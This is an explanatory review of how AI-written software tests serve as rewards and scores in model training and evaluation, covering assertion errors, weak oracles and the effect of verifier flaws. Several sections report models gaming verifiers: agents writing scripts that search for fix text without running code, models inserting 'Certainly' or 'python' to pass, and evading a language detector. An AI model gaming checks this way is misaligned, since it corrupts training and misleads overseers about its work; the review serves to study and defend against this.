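# Human review of AI-written tests used for training and evaluation

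## What a test is, and how a model-written test becomes a reward or a score

A software test is a program that runs another program on chosen inputs and reports pass or fail. Programmers write tests to catch their own mistakes. AI companies also use tests to grade the code that language models write, and the grades determine which answers earn a reward in training and which count as correct in an evaluation. Language models now write many of these tests too. If a test is flawed, training can reward wrong code or fail to reward correct code until someone notices. In human review, people look for such flaws before or after a test goes into use.

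### The parts of a test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and the oracle, which decides whether that output is correct. The review's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns false, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The test can confirm this only if it is given the right answer for 1900, usually in an assertion, a line that states what must be true of the result. An assertion can give the exact value or a weaker condition, such as that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. The weaker condition is easier to write, but a program that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year still satisfies it.

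The hard part of a test is the oracle, which supplies the right answers. For most real programs nobody has them in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem. A language model offers an easy way around it because it will write assertions for any function, but two assertions that look identical can have very different bases. One may encode a written specification, while another may encode whatever the code did when the model read it. The second kind will catch later changes but miss existing bugs. Agreement between several programs can also stand in for the right answer, though it is weaker evidence if one model wrote them all than if independent programmers did. Some assertions are based only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies in the review describe oracles that use no specification. Mughal and Bilal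 rank these sources by argument and did not measure error rates, but their ranking suggests that reviewers can usefully start by asking what evidence supports each assertion.

The verifier is the whole automatic check that turns an answer into a reward or a score. For code it is mostly a set of tests, but for other work it may be a second model that grades the answer against a list of criteria. A reference solution is one that people take to be correct, such as the fix a project's developers accepted, and it is used to check the tests.

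### A generated assertion with two errors

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, introduce their experiment on how programmers judge such lines with an example small enough to follow in full. The function `has_close_elements` takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It must return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. In the example, a developer asks a language model for an oracle and gets a line that, with two of its variables renamed, runs as follows (`ret` stands for whatever the function returned):

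```
assert not ret or any(abs(x - y) < threshold for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

In words, the condition is that either the function returned False or the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold. This sounds much like the task.

Because of `not ret or`, the assertion holds whenever the function returns False, whatever is in the list. The test therefore leaves half of the required behaviour unchecked, and a program that returns False for every list will pass. This is a false accept, meaning that the test passes a wrong solution.

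The other error is the condition `x != y` at the end of the assertion. It is meant to stop the test from comparing an entry with itself, since that distance is always zero. But `x` and `y` hold values rather than positions, so the condition also skips separate entries that happen to be equal. For the list 2.0, 5.0, 2.0 with a threshold of 1.0, a correct program returns True because two of the entries are zero apart. The assertion finds no unequal pair within the threshold, so it fails the correct program, which is a false reject. It would also pass a program that returns the wrong answer, False.

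Kaufman and colleagues call the first an error of completeness and the second an error of correctness. The repair is short (replacing `not ret or` with `ret ==`, and comparing positions), but the errors are easy to miss. A list of random decimals seldom contains a repeat, so the second error stays hidden until someone thinks to test a list that has one.

### How a verdict becomes a reward or a score

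In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task multiple times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make what the successful attempts did more likely. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell training tasks. They report that common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

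The adjustment is based only on the grade. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, points out that a test's false accepts therefore reinforce wrong behaviour and its false rejects penalise correct behaviour. An evaluation uses the same kinds of task and test to produce a score, typically the share of tasks solved, and leaves the weights unchanged. Barber and Denain found that companies sell such tasks for both purposes. One startup employee estimated that there were perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks.

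A solution normally has to pass every test in the set. In *HARDTESTS* (2025), a collection of programming-contest problems with generated tests, He, Choi and colleagues write the rule as a chain of "and"s. If each test consists of an input *a* and a checker *c*, then a program *y* counts as correct when

*c*₁(*y*(*a*₁)) and *c*₂(*y*(*a*₂)) and … and *c*ₙ(*y*(*a*ₙ))

are all true. Under this rule the two errors in the running example are not equally easy to make good. A second, sounder test can catch the program that always returns False, so more tests can make up for an assertion that checks too little. Nothing that anyone adds to the set can rescue a correct program which one faulty assertion has already failed.

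### Why models write the tests

Online programming contests judge submissions with hidden tests written by people, and He and colleagues found that these tests were proprietary for 80% of the problems they studied. Correct solutions were public for almost all the problems, so a model could write new inputs, and running the solutions on them could give the expected outputs. For ordinary software, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), who turn public code repositories into training tasks, say that a shortage of large task collections with reliable test suites constrains reinforcement learning.

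Price is another reason to have models write tests. He and colleagues paid about 23 US cents per problem in fees to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate the tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a complete training task at $200 to $2,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a contest problem comes ready-made and a commercial task has to be invented, but the gap is wide enough to explain the appeal of model-written tests.

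Tests may also be easier to write than solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model can often produce a test without being able to solve the whole problem. For `has_close_elements`, the model would only need to write down the list `[2.0, 5.0, 2.0]`, the threshold 1.0 and the answer True. This applies to tests with one input and one expected output, but the assertion in the running example had to describe the right result for every possible list, which is nearly as much work as writing the function.

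The volume of tests also makes human review difficult. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from the Qwen team, built 807,693 training tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants spent a little over two minutes on each question about a single short assertion. At that pace, reading one line of each task's verifier once would take some 30,000 hours, and a verifier for a real repository is usually longer than a line.

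### From task description to reward

In software engineering, the task description is often an existing bug report, and the change that fixed the bug becomes the reference solution. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, restores the repository to its state before the fix and writes a script to serve as the verifier. Chen and colleagues let their agent call the tests that the project's developers had added with the fix or, where those had no simple way to run, write new ones. So a model wrote every verifier in their collection, including those that use assertions written by people.

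For contest problems, the model's part can be much smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), it writes only the code that produces inputs. The expected outputs come from running human solutions already known to be correct, and a set of tests is kept only if at least two of these solutions agree on every output. He et al. used a similar method, but for about a quarter of their problems a plain comparison of outputs was not enough, for example because the order of the results did not matter. For those problems, a model also wrote the function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent, which is part of the oracle. When the outputs come from human solutions, the mistakes in the running example are very unlikely, because no model has to state the right result. But the method needs several correct solutions from the start, which contests have but newly invented tasks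 usually lack.

An automatic filter comes next. The standard check for repository tasks runs the verifier twice. The verifier must fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. Chen and colleagues found this check too weak on its own, since an agent can satisfy it with a script that searches the source files for the text of the fix and never runs the program. They had a model inspect each script and reject those that did this. Even a verifier that runs the program and passes the check has only been shown to distinguish two versions of the code, and its result on any other version is unknown. For example, a correct `has_close_elements` always satisfies the faulty assertion on lists without repeated numbers.

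For this reason, some labs add model-based reviewers that compare the test with the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes several layers of this review for its software tasks. In one layer, a model checks whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the description and the visible code, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether they would reject a trivial or incomplete solution. The model answers each question three times, and a single valid "no" removes the task.

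People can review tests at several points in this process. The most thorough option is to read every test that passes the filters. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a set of generated software tasks, did this and also used people at the start. They inspected a pilot batch by hand, sorted the reasons for rejecting tasks into a list, and gave that list to a model as its review criteria. Reviewing at the end is difficult because the obvious failures are gone and the remaining flaws are the ones the earlier checks missed.

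With hundreds of thousands of tasks, people can read only a sample. *The Verification Horizon* rates review by human experts as faithful to what the user wanted and hard to game, but impossible to scale. The Qwen team therefore had people label a limited set of tasks and used the labels to evaluate its model-based judge, which then filtered the rest. Badertdinov and colleagues also validated their judges against human-checked labels, and Reflection had expert annotators find where a judge's decisions had drifted from the check's purpose. For most tests in such a collection, human judgement enters only through a model that agreed with people often enough on other tests.

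A lab could also have people review only the disputed cases, where two reference solutions give different outputs or one of three model calls rejects the test. The pipelines above mostly discard these cases. When tasks are plentiful, discarding them costs less than paying someone to settle the dispute, but it presumably loses some sound tests too.

Finally, reviewers can examine a test's results once it is in use. In Reflection's training runs for software tasks, the system applied the model's code change in a separate environment, ran the verifier there, and used the verdict as the reward unless a further judge classified the solution as a hack. Such runs leave a record of attempts and grades. For command-line tasks, Reflection had both people and models review the tasks together with real attempts, then repaired or dropped those with faulty verifiers. Reviewers can start with tasks that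 no attempt solves, since these may be very hard or may have a test that fails everything. The Qwen team found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among these than among tasks that its model solved often. Results can also reveal false accepts, which are wrong programs that passed. Someone reading only the test would have to think of those programs first. However, by the time results are available, the reward may already have changed the model.

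## The ways model-written tests go wrong, and how often

A flawed test passes wrong solutions or fails correct ones, and some tests, like the `has_close_elements` assertion, do both. The result depends largely on the kind of flaw. A test that asserts nothing or covers too few inputs passes wrong solutions, while one that requires details the task never stated fails correct ones. An assertion that copies the behaviour of faulty code passes the faulty program and fails the repaired one.

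A contest problem that He and colleagues discuss is simple enough to illustrate every case. Given two whole numbers between 1 and 100, a program must divide the first by the second, with an error of at most 0.001. In the tests below, `ratio(t, x)` is a Python function meant to do this. One wrong version drops the fractional part, so `ratio(7, 2)` returns 3 instead of 3.5.

### Missing and weak assertions

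```
def test_ratio():
    ratio(7, 2)
```

This test runs the function and ignores the result, so it fails only if the program crashes. Adding `assert ratio(7, 2) is not None` would hardly help, since a return value of 3 would also pass.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) counted how often coding agents write tests like this in public projects. They took 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse, from 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The pull requests were written by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They combined each pull request's changes to the same test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A script searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing frameworks and put each patch into one of eight categories, labelled W for weak or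 S for strong. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Category | What the added lines contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | No assertion | `ratio(7, 2)` |
| W2 | Only checks that something exists | `assert ratio(7, 2) is not None` |
| W3 | Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | `assertTrue(is_valid(order))` |
| W4 | Only checks that the code called a stand-in for another component | `mailer.assert_called_once()` |
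| W5 | Only a comparison with saved output from an earlier run | `expect(page).toMatchSnapshot()` |
| S1 | A comparison with a value | `assert ratio(7, 2) == 3.5` |
| S2 | A check for an error, a type or a contained item | `assert "total" in report` |
| S3 | Two or more different strong kinds | S1 and S2 together |

The weak categories made up 80.2% of the patches. S1 accounted for 11.3% and S3 for 5.7%, which leaves about 3% for S2. Counting W4 and W5 as strong would have changed the total by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the weak patches had no assertion or checked only that a value existed or was true. The share of newly created test files with a strong oracle varied widely by agent, from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The type of work made less difference, with strong oracles in 18.2% of patches for new features and 25.6% of patches for bug fixes.

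The 80.2% figure probably overstates the problem. The script checked only added lines, so when an agent changed an input in an existing test and left a sound assertion alone, the patch counted as W1. The range of 18% to 67% for new files is more reliable because they don't have this problem. Text patterns are also a crude guide to quality. The script agreed with the authors' labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches, but even perfect agreement would not show whether an assertion is right. `assert ratio(7, 2) == 3` counts as strong, although it is wrong. `assertTrue(has_close_elements([2.0, 5.0, 2.0], 1.0))` counts as weak, although the function returns only True or False and there is nothing more to check. The agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, and Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so the total mostly describes one early agent. These tests also accompanied changes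 to ordinary software and were not written to grade a model.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) uses the same collection of pull requests, called AIDev, but finds almost the opposite. It puts the rate of strong assertions at 85.4% for agents and 88.1% for people. The two studies probably measured different quantities, since their results would otherwise contradict each other. *Beyond Test Presence* used Python's own parser, which needs complete source code, so it presumably read whole Python files and not just added lines. Its rate may also be a share of assertions, in which case tests without any would not be counted. Whatever the explanation, the 80.2% is a poor estimate of how many complete tests check nothing.

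### Whether maintainers merged weakly tested changes

Banik and colleagues also found that maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests with only weak test patches and 59.7% of those that had an S3 patch. The S3 pull requests added 4.2 times as much code, drew 2.4 times as much review activity and went to repositories with 3.8 times as many stars, so the gap in merge rates may not reflect a preference among reviewers for weaker tests.

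The mix of agents also affects the merge rates. Weakly tested pull requests merged 52% of the time for Claude Code and 44% for Copilot, so the overall rate of 72.6% must be largely due to other agents, most likely Codex. Within each of these two agents the order reversed, and S3 pull requests merged more often than weakly tested ones, at 62% for Claude Code and 49% for Copilot.

In a regression that adjusted for agent, size, repository popularity, task type and programming language, S3 pull requests had an odds ratio of 1.28 for merging. The odds are the chance that a pull request merges divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 1.28 would raise a 60% chance of merging to about 66%.

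The raw rates show that weak tests don't prevent merging. They don't show how often reviewers detect weak tests, because nobody recorded whether reviewers opened the test files or noticed what was missing. A maintainer may see that a test is empty and merge a useful change anyway. The adjusted result doesn't establish that reviewers reward good tests, either. Careful developers may get both better code and better tests out of an agent, and Banik and colleagues say they could not adjust for factors such as developer experience and automatic merging. The patches also combine every commit in a pull request, including any made after review began, so some strong assertions may be there because a reviewer asked for them.

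### Assertions that record what the code does

```
def test_ratio():
    assert ratio(7, 2) == 3
```

A model that reads or runs the faulty version of `ratio` can easily write this line. The test then passes on the faulty code and fails once someone fixes it. In a training task, the code the model reads is often the reference solution, so a mistake there could lead to a test that rejects correct solutions.

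*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) was an early study of this tendency. It used code from 24 Java repositories and four models that are now old: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral. In one experiment, a model saw a method and a test and had to say whether the test's assertion was correct. The researchers then kept the correct assertions but replaced the code with mutants, which are copies containing a small deliberate error. The assertions were still correct, but the models said so less often. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions with the correct code and 47% with the mutants. DeepSeek V3 went from 55% to 39%. Descriptive test and variable names helped the models work out what the code was meant to do. When the researchers replaced them with labels such as `test0` and `var1`,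 GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points. The experiment tested how models judge assertions, so it is only indirect evidence about the assertions they write.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the written tests directly, with a more recent model. They planted small errors in the code of 145 real pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only errors that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the old code and the faulty new code, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test over up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code. Running each test on both the faulty and the correct version gave four outcomes:

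| Faulty code | Correct code | Effect | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | locks the error in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the error | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | misses the error | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | is itself broken | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that asserted buggy behavior were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed a bug. In one SciPy example, the planted bug inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call crashed, and the generated test asserted that the call must raise an error. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the tests that asserted buggy behavior also asserted that the code must raise an error. A reviewer could therefore look at these assertions first.

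The model's instructions explain much of this result. It was told to produce a test that passed on the code it had, and ordinary test generators discard any test that doesn't. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) used older models, did not revise or discard failing tests, and got very different results. For each of 36 real Java bugs, they took the developers' test that exposes the bug, removed its assertions, and asked StarCoder or GPT-4o-mini to write new ones from the buggy code, without saying that the code had a bug. When the prompt included the whole class, 54% of the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code. Another 17% failed on both and 24% did not compile, so only about 5% passed on the buggy code. The task was easier in one respect, because the inputs were already known to trigger the bug. Even so, the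 difference suggests that faulty behaviour gets into tests partly because the pipeline revises or discards tests that fail on the code.

### Low coverage

```
def test_ratio():
    assert abs(ratio(8, 2) - 4) <= 0.001
```

Here the assertion is correct and allows the stated error. But 8 divided by 2 is a whole number, so the wrong version of `ratio`, which drops the fraction, still passes. A reviewer who reads only the assertion will find nothing wrong.

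Contest problems make this flaw easy to isolate, because the model often has to supply only the inputs. TACO, a collection of contest problems that predates HARDTESTS, includes tests made this way. He and colleagues report that TACO has a false positive rate of more than 90% on difficult problems. The matching figure in their results is the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Among the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, wrote for the hardest Codeforces problems in their comparison, only 9.8% of those that passed TACO's tests were correct.

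Tests can catch most wrong programs even when most of the programs that pass are wrong. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs and 10 of them are correct. If the tests pass all 10 and also 9% of the 990 wrong ones, they catch 91% of the wrong programs, but about 99 programs pass and 90% of those are wrong. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore depends on the model writing the programs as well as on the tests. For GPT-4o's programs on the same problems, it was 37%. With HARDTESTS the share was lower for both models, but half of the small model's passing programs and a fifth of GPT-4o's were still wrong.

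Many of the wrong programs that passed the tests gave correct answers too slowly. One problem asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A program that works through every pair takes far too long on a list that size, but it passed because TACO's lists were short. In another problem, even long random lists failed to expose a slow program because it reached its worst case only on a steadily falling sequence. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) also found that models had particular trouble catching slow programs. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 on programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9 on programs that exceeded the time limit. The study found a substantial gap between the leading models of the time and human experts.

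Coverage gets worse when a model must also supply the expected output. He et al. compared two methods on 165 problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the existing AceCoder method, the model writes inputs and outputs together, and a filter then removes any test that a stronger model's solution fails. The false accept rate was 32%. It fell to 18% when the model instead wrote a slow but simple solution, which was run to get the outputs. False rejects were between 2% and 3% for both methods. He et al. say the AceCoder tests were weaker because the model mostly writes small cases whose outputs it can work out reliably, and the filter tends to remove longer tests, which more often contain mistakes. For a problem that allowed 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, AceCoder's tests never used more than five of each.

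Better models write better tests. On a sample of 500 problems, using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to write the HARDTESTS inputs raised the share of passing programs that were correct from 84% to 93% at the hardest level. Both models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

### Over-strict tests and invented requirements

```
def test_ratio():
    assert ratio(1, 3) == 0.3333333333333333
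```

The task allows an error of 0.001, but this test allows none, so it fails a correct program that returns 0.3333. TACO's tests for the original contest problem had the same flaw. They compared outputs as text and rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places. Across all the AtCoder problems compared, TACO's tests rejected 29% of GPT-4o's correct programs and HARDTESTS rejected 2%. He and colleagues don't break these rejections down by cause, but a major difference is that HARDTESTS has a function to recognise equivalent outputs where a problem needs one.

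A test can also be too strict by requiring behaviour that the task never mentions:

```
def test_ratio():
    assert ratio(5, 0) is None
```

The second number is always at least 1, so a program may do anything when it is 0. A test that requires specific behavior for 0 looks thorough, so the mistake is hard to spot without rereading the task description.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) includes a realistic example of a test that may check for the wrong behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for a function in the program youtube-dl that reads the times in subtitle files. In a comment, the model assumed that the bug was a failure to read times that begin with a decimal point, and it reasoned that `.5s` could be a valid time. It then asserted that the function must return 0.5. The paper counts such inputs in the test's favour because they expose cases that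 the function silently fails to handle. But the model inferred the requirement from common practice, so the test would fail a correct program if the subtitle format doesn't allow `.5s`.

None of these studies measured how often models invent requirements. The best-known counts come from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tests people wrote.

### How model-written tests compare with human ones

Most of these flaws also appear in human-written tests, so the rates mean little without a comparison. Two studies of the AIDev pull requests found that tests by agents and people had similar surface features. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examined TypeScript projects and found a median of two assertions in tests written entirely by an agent, against one in the other tests. The study covered only the latest release of each project, so it did not count an agent-written test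 as the agent's if a developer had since deleted or edited it.

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, searched 6,582 pull requests with agent involvement and 3,122 human ones for "test smells", patterns in test code that often signal poor quality. The differences between the two groups were negligible. One smell, Unknown Test, conventionally means a test without any assertion. Among pull requests that touched test files, those with agent involvement added an average of 4.1 Unknown Tests and human ones 1.9, but one agent pull request added 7,624. Without it, the agent average would be about 1.4.

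Unlike the previous two studies, Vathana and colleagues ran tests against faulty programs. They used 29 real bugs from Python projects and counted a test as catching a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5 (17.2%). The two sets of tests executed nearly the same share of the code, 88.5% and 84.8% of lines, so line coverage would not have shown the difference.

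The comparison unfairly favors the model over people. The model's prompt could include the description of the bug and the change that fixed it, whereas the human tests were written before the bug was known or were unrelated to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this. The choice of bugs also favors the model, since a bug that existing tests caught at once would rarely have lasted long enough to enter a collection of historical bugs. The model also had access to related test files, which may have contained the developers' own test for the bug. It would be fairer to compare the model with developers who write a test while fixing the bug. They would presumably score close to 29, since each of the 29 bugs came with at least one test that failed before the fix. Vathana and colleagues did set up eight tasks in which a researcher and the model had the same information, but they measured fault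 detection only on the 29 bugs.

The result is more useful as a measure of the model alone. An agent that builds a training task from a repository can also see the fix, much as Gemini could here. Even with the fix, Gemini failed to produce a working test for 9 of the 29 bugs. The standard before-and-after check would have rejected all nine. It would have accepted the other 20, including any that also required something like `.5s`, as long as the developers' fix met that requirement.

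## What flawed tests do to training and to reported scores

Equally common flaws can do very different amounts of damage. Some shift a score by a few points, while others can undo what a model has learned. The damage depends on the direction of the error and on whether a model can learn to cause it.

### The effect on a score

Suppose a model's answers are correct with probability *p*. Let *a* be the chance that a correct answer passes the tests and *b* the chance that a wrong answer passes. The measured pass rate, *q*, is then

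*q* = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

With perfect tests, *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the measured rate equals the true one. If a model is right half the time and the tests pass 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. False rejects take 5 points off the true score and false accepts add 10, so the measured rate is 5 points too high.

A model that is right two thirds of the time would score exactly two thirds on the same tests, because the errors cancel. An accurate score therefore doesn't prove that the tests are accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time would score only 83%, so its true lead of 40 points over the first model would shrink to 28. In general, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*, which is 0.7 here.

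This rule assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for both models, but *b* depends on the mistakes a model makes. If a test set fails to reject slow programs, as TACO's did, a model that often writes slow programs gains more than one that makes other mistakes. The flaw can then change which model scores higher.

### The effect on one training step

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. An answer's reward is 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it.

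Suppose a model writes eight programs. Two are correct and pass, one is wrong and passes, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing program gets about −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the wrong program that passed as strongly as the two correct ones. With sound tests, the wrong program would have gotten an advantage of about −0.58, and the correct ones about +1.73.

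If the tests had instead made a false reject, failing all six wrong programs and one of the two correct ones, the rejected correct program would have received −0.38 and the other +2.65. Training would have discouraged one correct program, but it would still have reinforced only correct code. With a false accept, training reinforces some wrong code, and it reinforces only wrong code if no correct program passes.

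### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when such errors occur at random over a whole training run. A correct answer earns an average reward of *a* and a wrong one *b*. Subtracting the group average leaves the difference between them unchanged, so in a large group the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

(*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

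In the worked example this is 0.7/0.497, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for perfect tests. The sign depends only on *a* − *b*. If *a* is larger, training moves the model towards correct answers. If the two are equal, the model drifts, and if *b* is larger, it loses abilities it had. In this theory, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

To check this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They treated the verdict of each task's tests as correct, then flipped it at random for some answers. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks before training. The table shows its average accuracy after training, over five runs.

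| Correct answers that pass (*a*) | Wrong answers that pass (*b*) | *a* − *b* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In the second row, which has the worked example's error rates, the model still made nearly three quarters of the gain it made with correct verdicts. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they show that errors slow learning but not whether the model would eventually catch up. Either way, a lab with a fixed budget ends up with a worse model.

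The third and fourth rows have the same *a* − *b*, yet the false accepts did more harm than the false rejects. The formula suggests a reason. When few answers are correct and no wrong ones pass, passes are rare, so each one scores far above its group's average and training reinforces it strongly. By the same formula, false accepts should matter most on hard tasks, while false rejects would do more harm than false accepts on tasks that the model already solves more than half the time.

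### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Wrong programs passed at random in that experiment, but most real tests give the same result each time they run the same program. The faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` passes every program that always returns False, and a model can learn to write such programs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. The researchers used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of code, so they always knew the right answer. Their models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when the verifier made no errors. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time.

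Random errors mostly delayed learning, in line with the theory. Systematic false accepts did more lasting damage. When the verifier passed any answer close to the right number, accuracy rose and then stalled, because within about 50 steps nearly every answer passed and there was little left to learn from. Accuracy also stalled when the verifier passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and it collapsed when the word was "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

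The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. At first, an ordinary answer passed about 20% of the time and an answer containing the chosen word always passed, so training favoured the word whether or not the answer was right. The model put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, which was mostly sound, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. As either habit spread, *b* rose towards 1 and the useful difference *a* − *b* disappeared. With random errors, *b* stays fixed because no habit makes a wrong answer more likely to pass.

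Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases caused collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers and a stall if they tended to appear in better ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers faded away.

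A verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number passed fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. It still produced worse results, probably because it trained the model to estimate consistently too high or too low. A reviewer who only counted the wrong answers that passed would have ranked these verifiers in the wrong order.

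Systematic false rejects did less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Similarly, the over-strict test for `ratio` might only teach a model to return every decimal place. But if a test requires something that no solver could guess, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the task.

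Scoring one training step in ten with a correct verifier was enough to prevent most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have stalled. Preventing collapse required using the correct verifier on every second step.

Some repeatable false accepts earn the same reward as correct runs, so training would neither encourage the error nor correct it. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, gave full reward to a run that sent the same payment request twice, just as they did for a single request. Abrich fixed the tests for this task and a similar one by adding an assertion to each that counted the new records. The new assertions rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

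### An experiment with the flaws of a real test set

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used flaws already in MBPP, a public benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before seeing the data. An extended version of the benchmark, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. No language model wrote the original tests, so the experiment is about low coverage in general, not model-written tests in particular.

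Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks in two sets of five runs, with 400 steps per run. One set used only the original tests as the reward, and the other used only the added tests. Zhang then scored the trained models on 292 other tasks, always using the larger, generated test sets.

The models trained on the original tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind those trained on the added ones. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest tolerable loss. The reward during training was much less accurate. It was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the added ones, but this apparent advantage disappeared on new tasks.

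The small gap is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the benefit. The added tests were also flawed. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.6% of them. In many of the other cases, the added tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or ran out of time. The experiment compared tests that passed too many programs with tests that sometimes failed correct ones, and the two harms may have partly cancelled out.

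The audit also shows how easily a reviewer can blame a program for a fault in the test. Under Zhang's first set of rules, 68.8% of the cases counted as real errors, but the figure fell as closer checks found more faults in the added tests. Anyone who trusted the larger test set would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

A check that took little compute showed where false accepts would occur. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the added tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false accepts that training later rewarded. On the tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false accepts.

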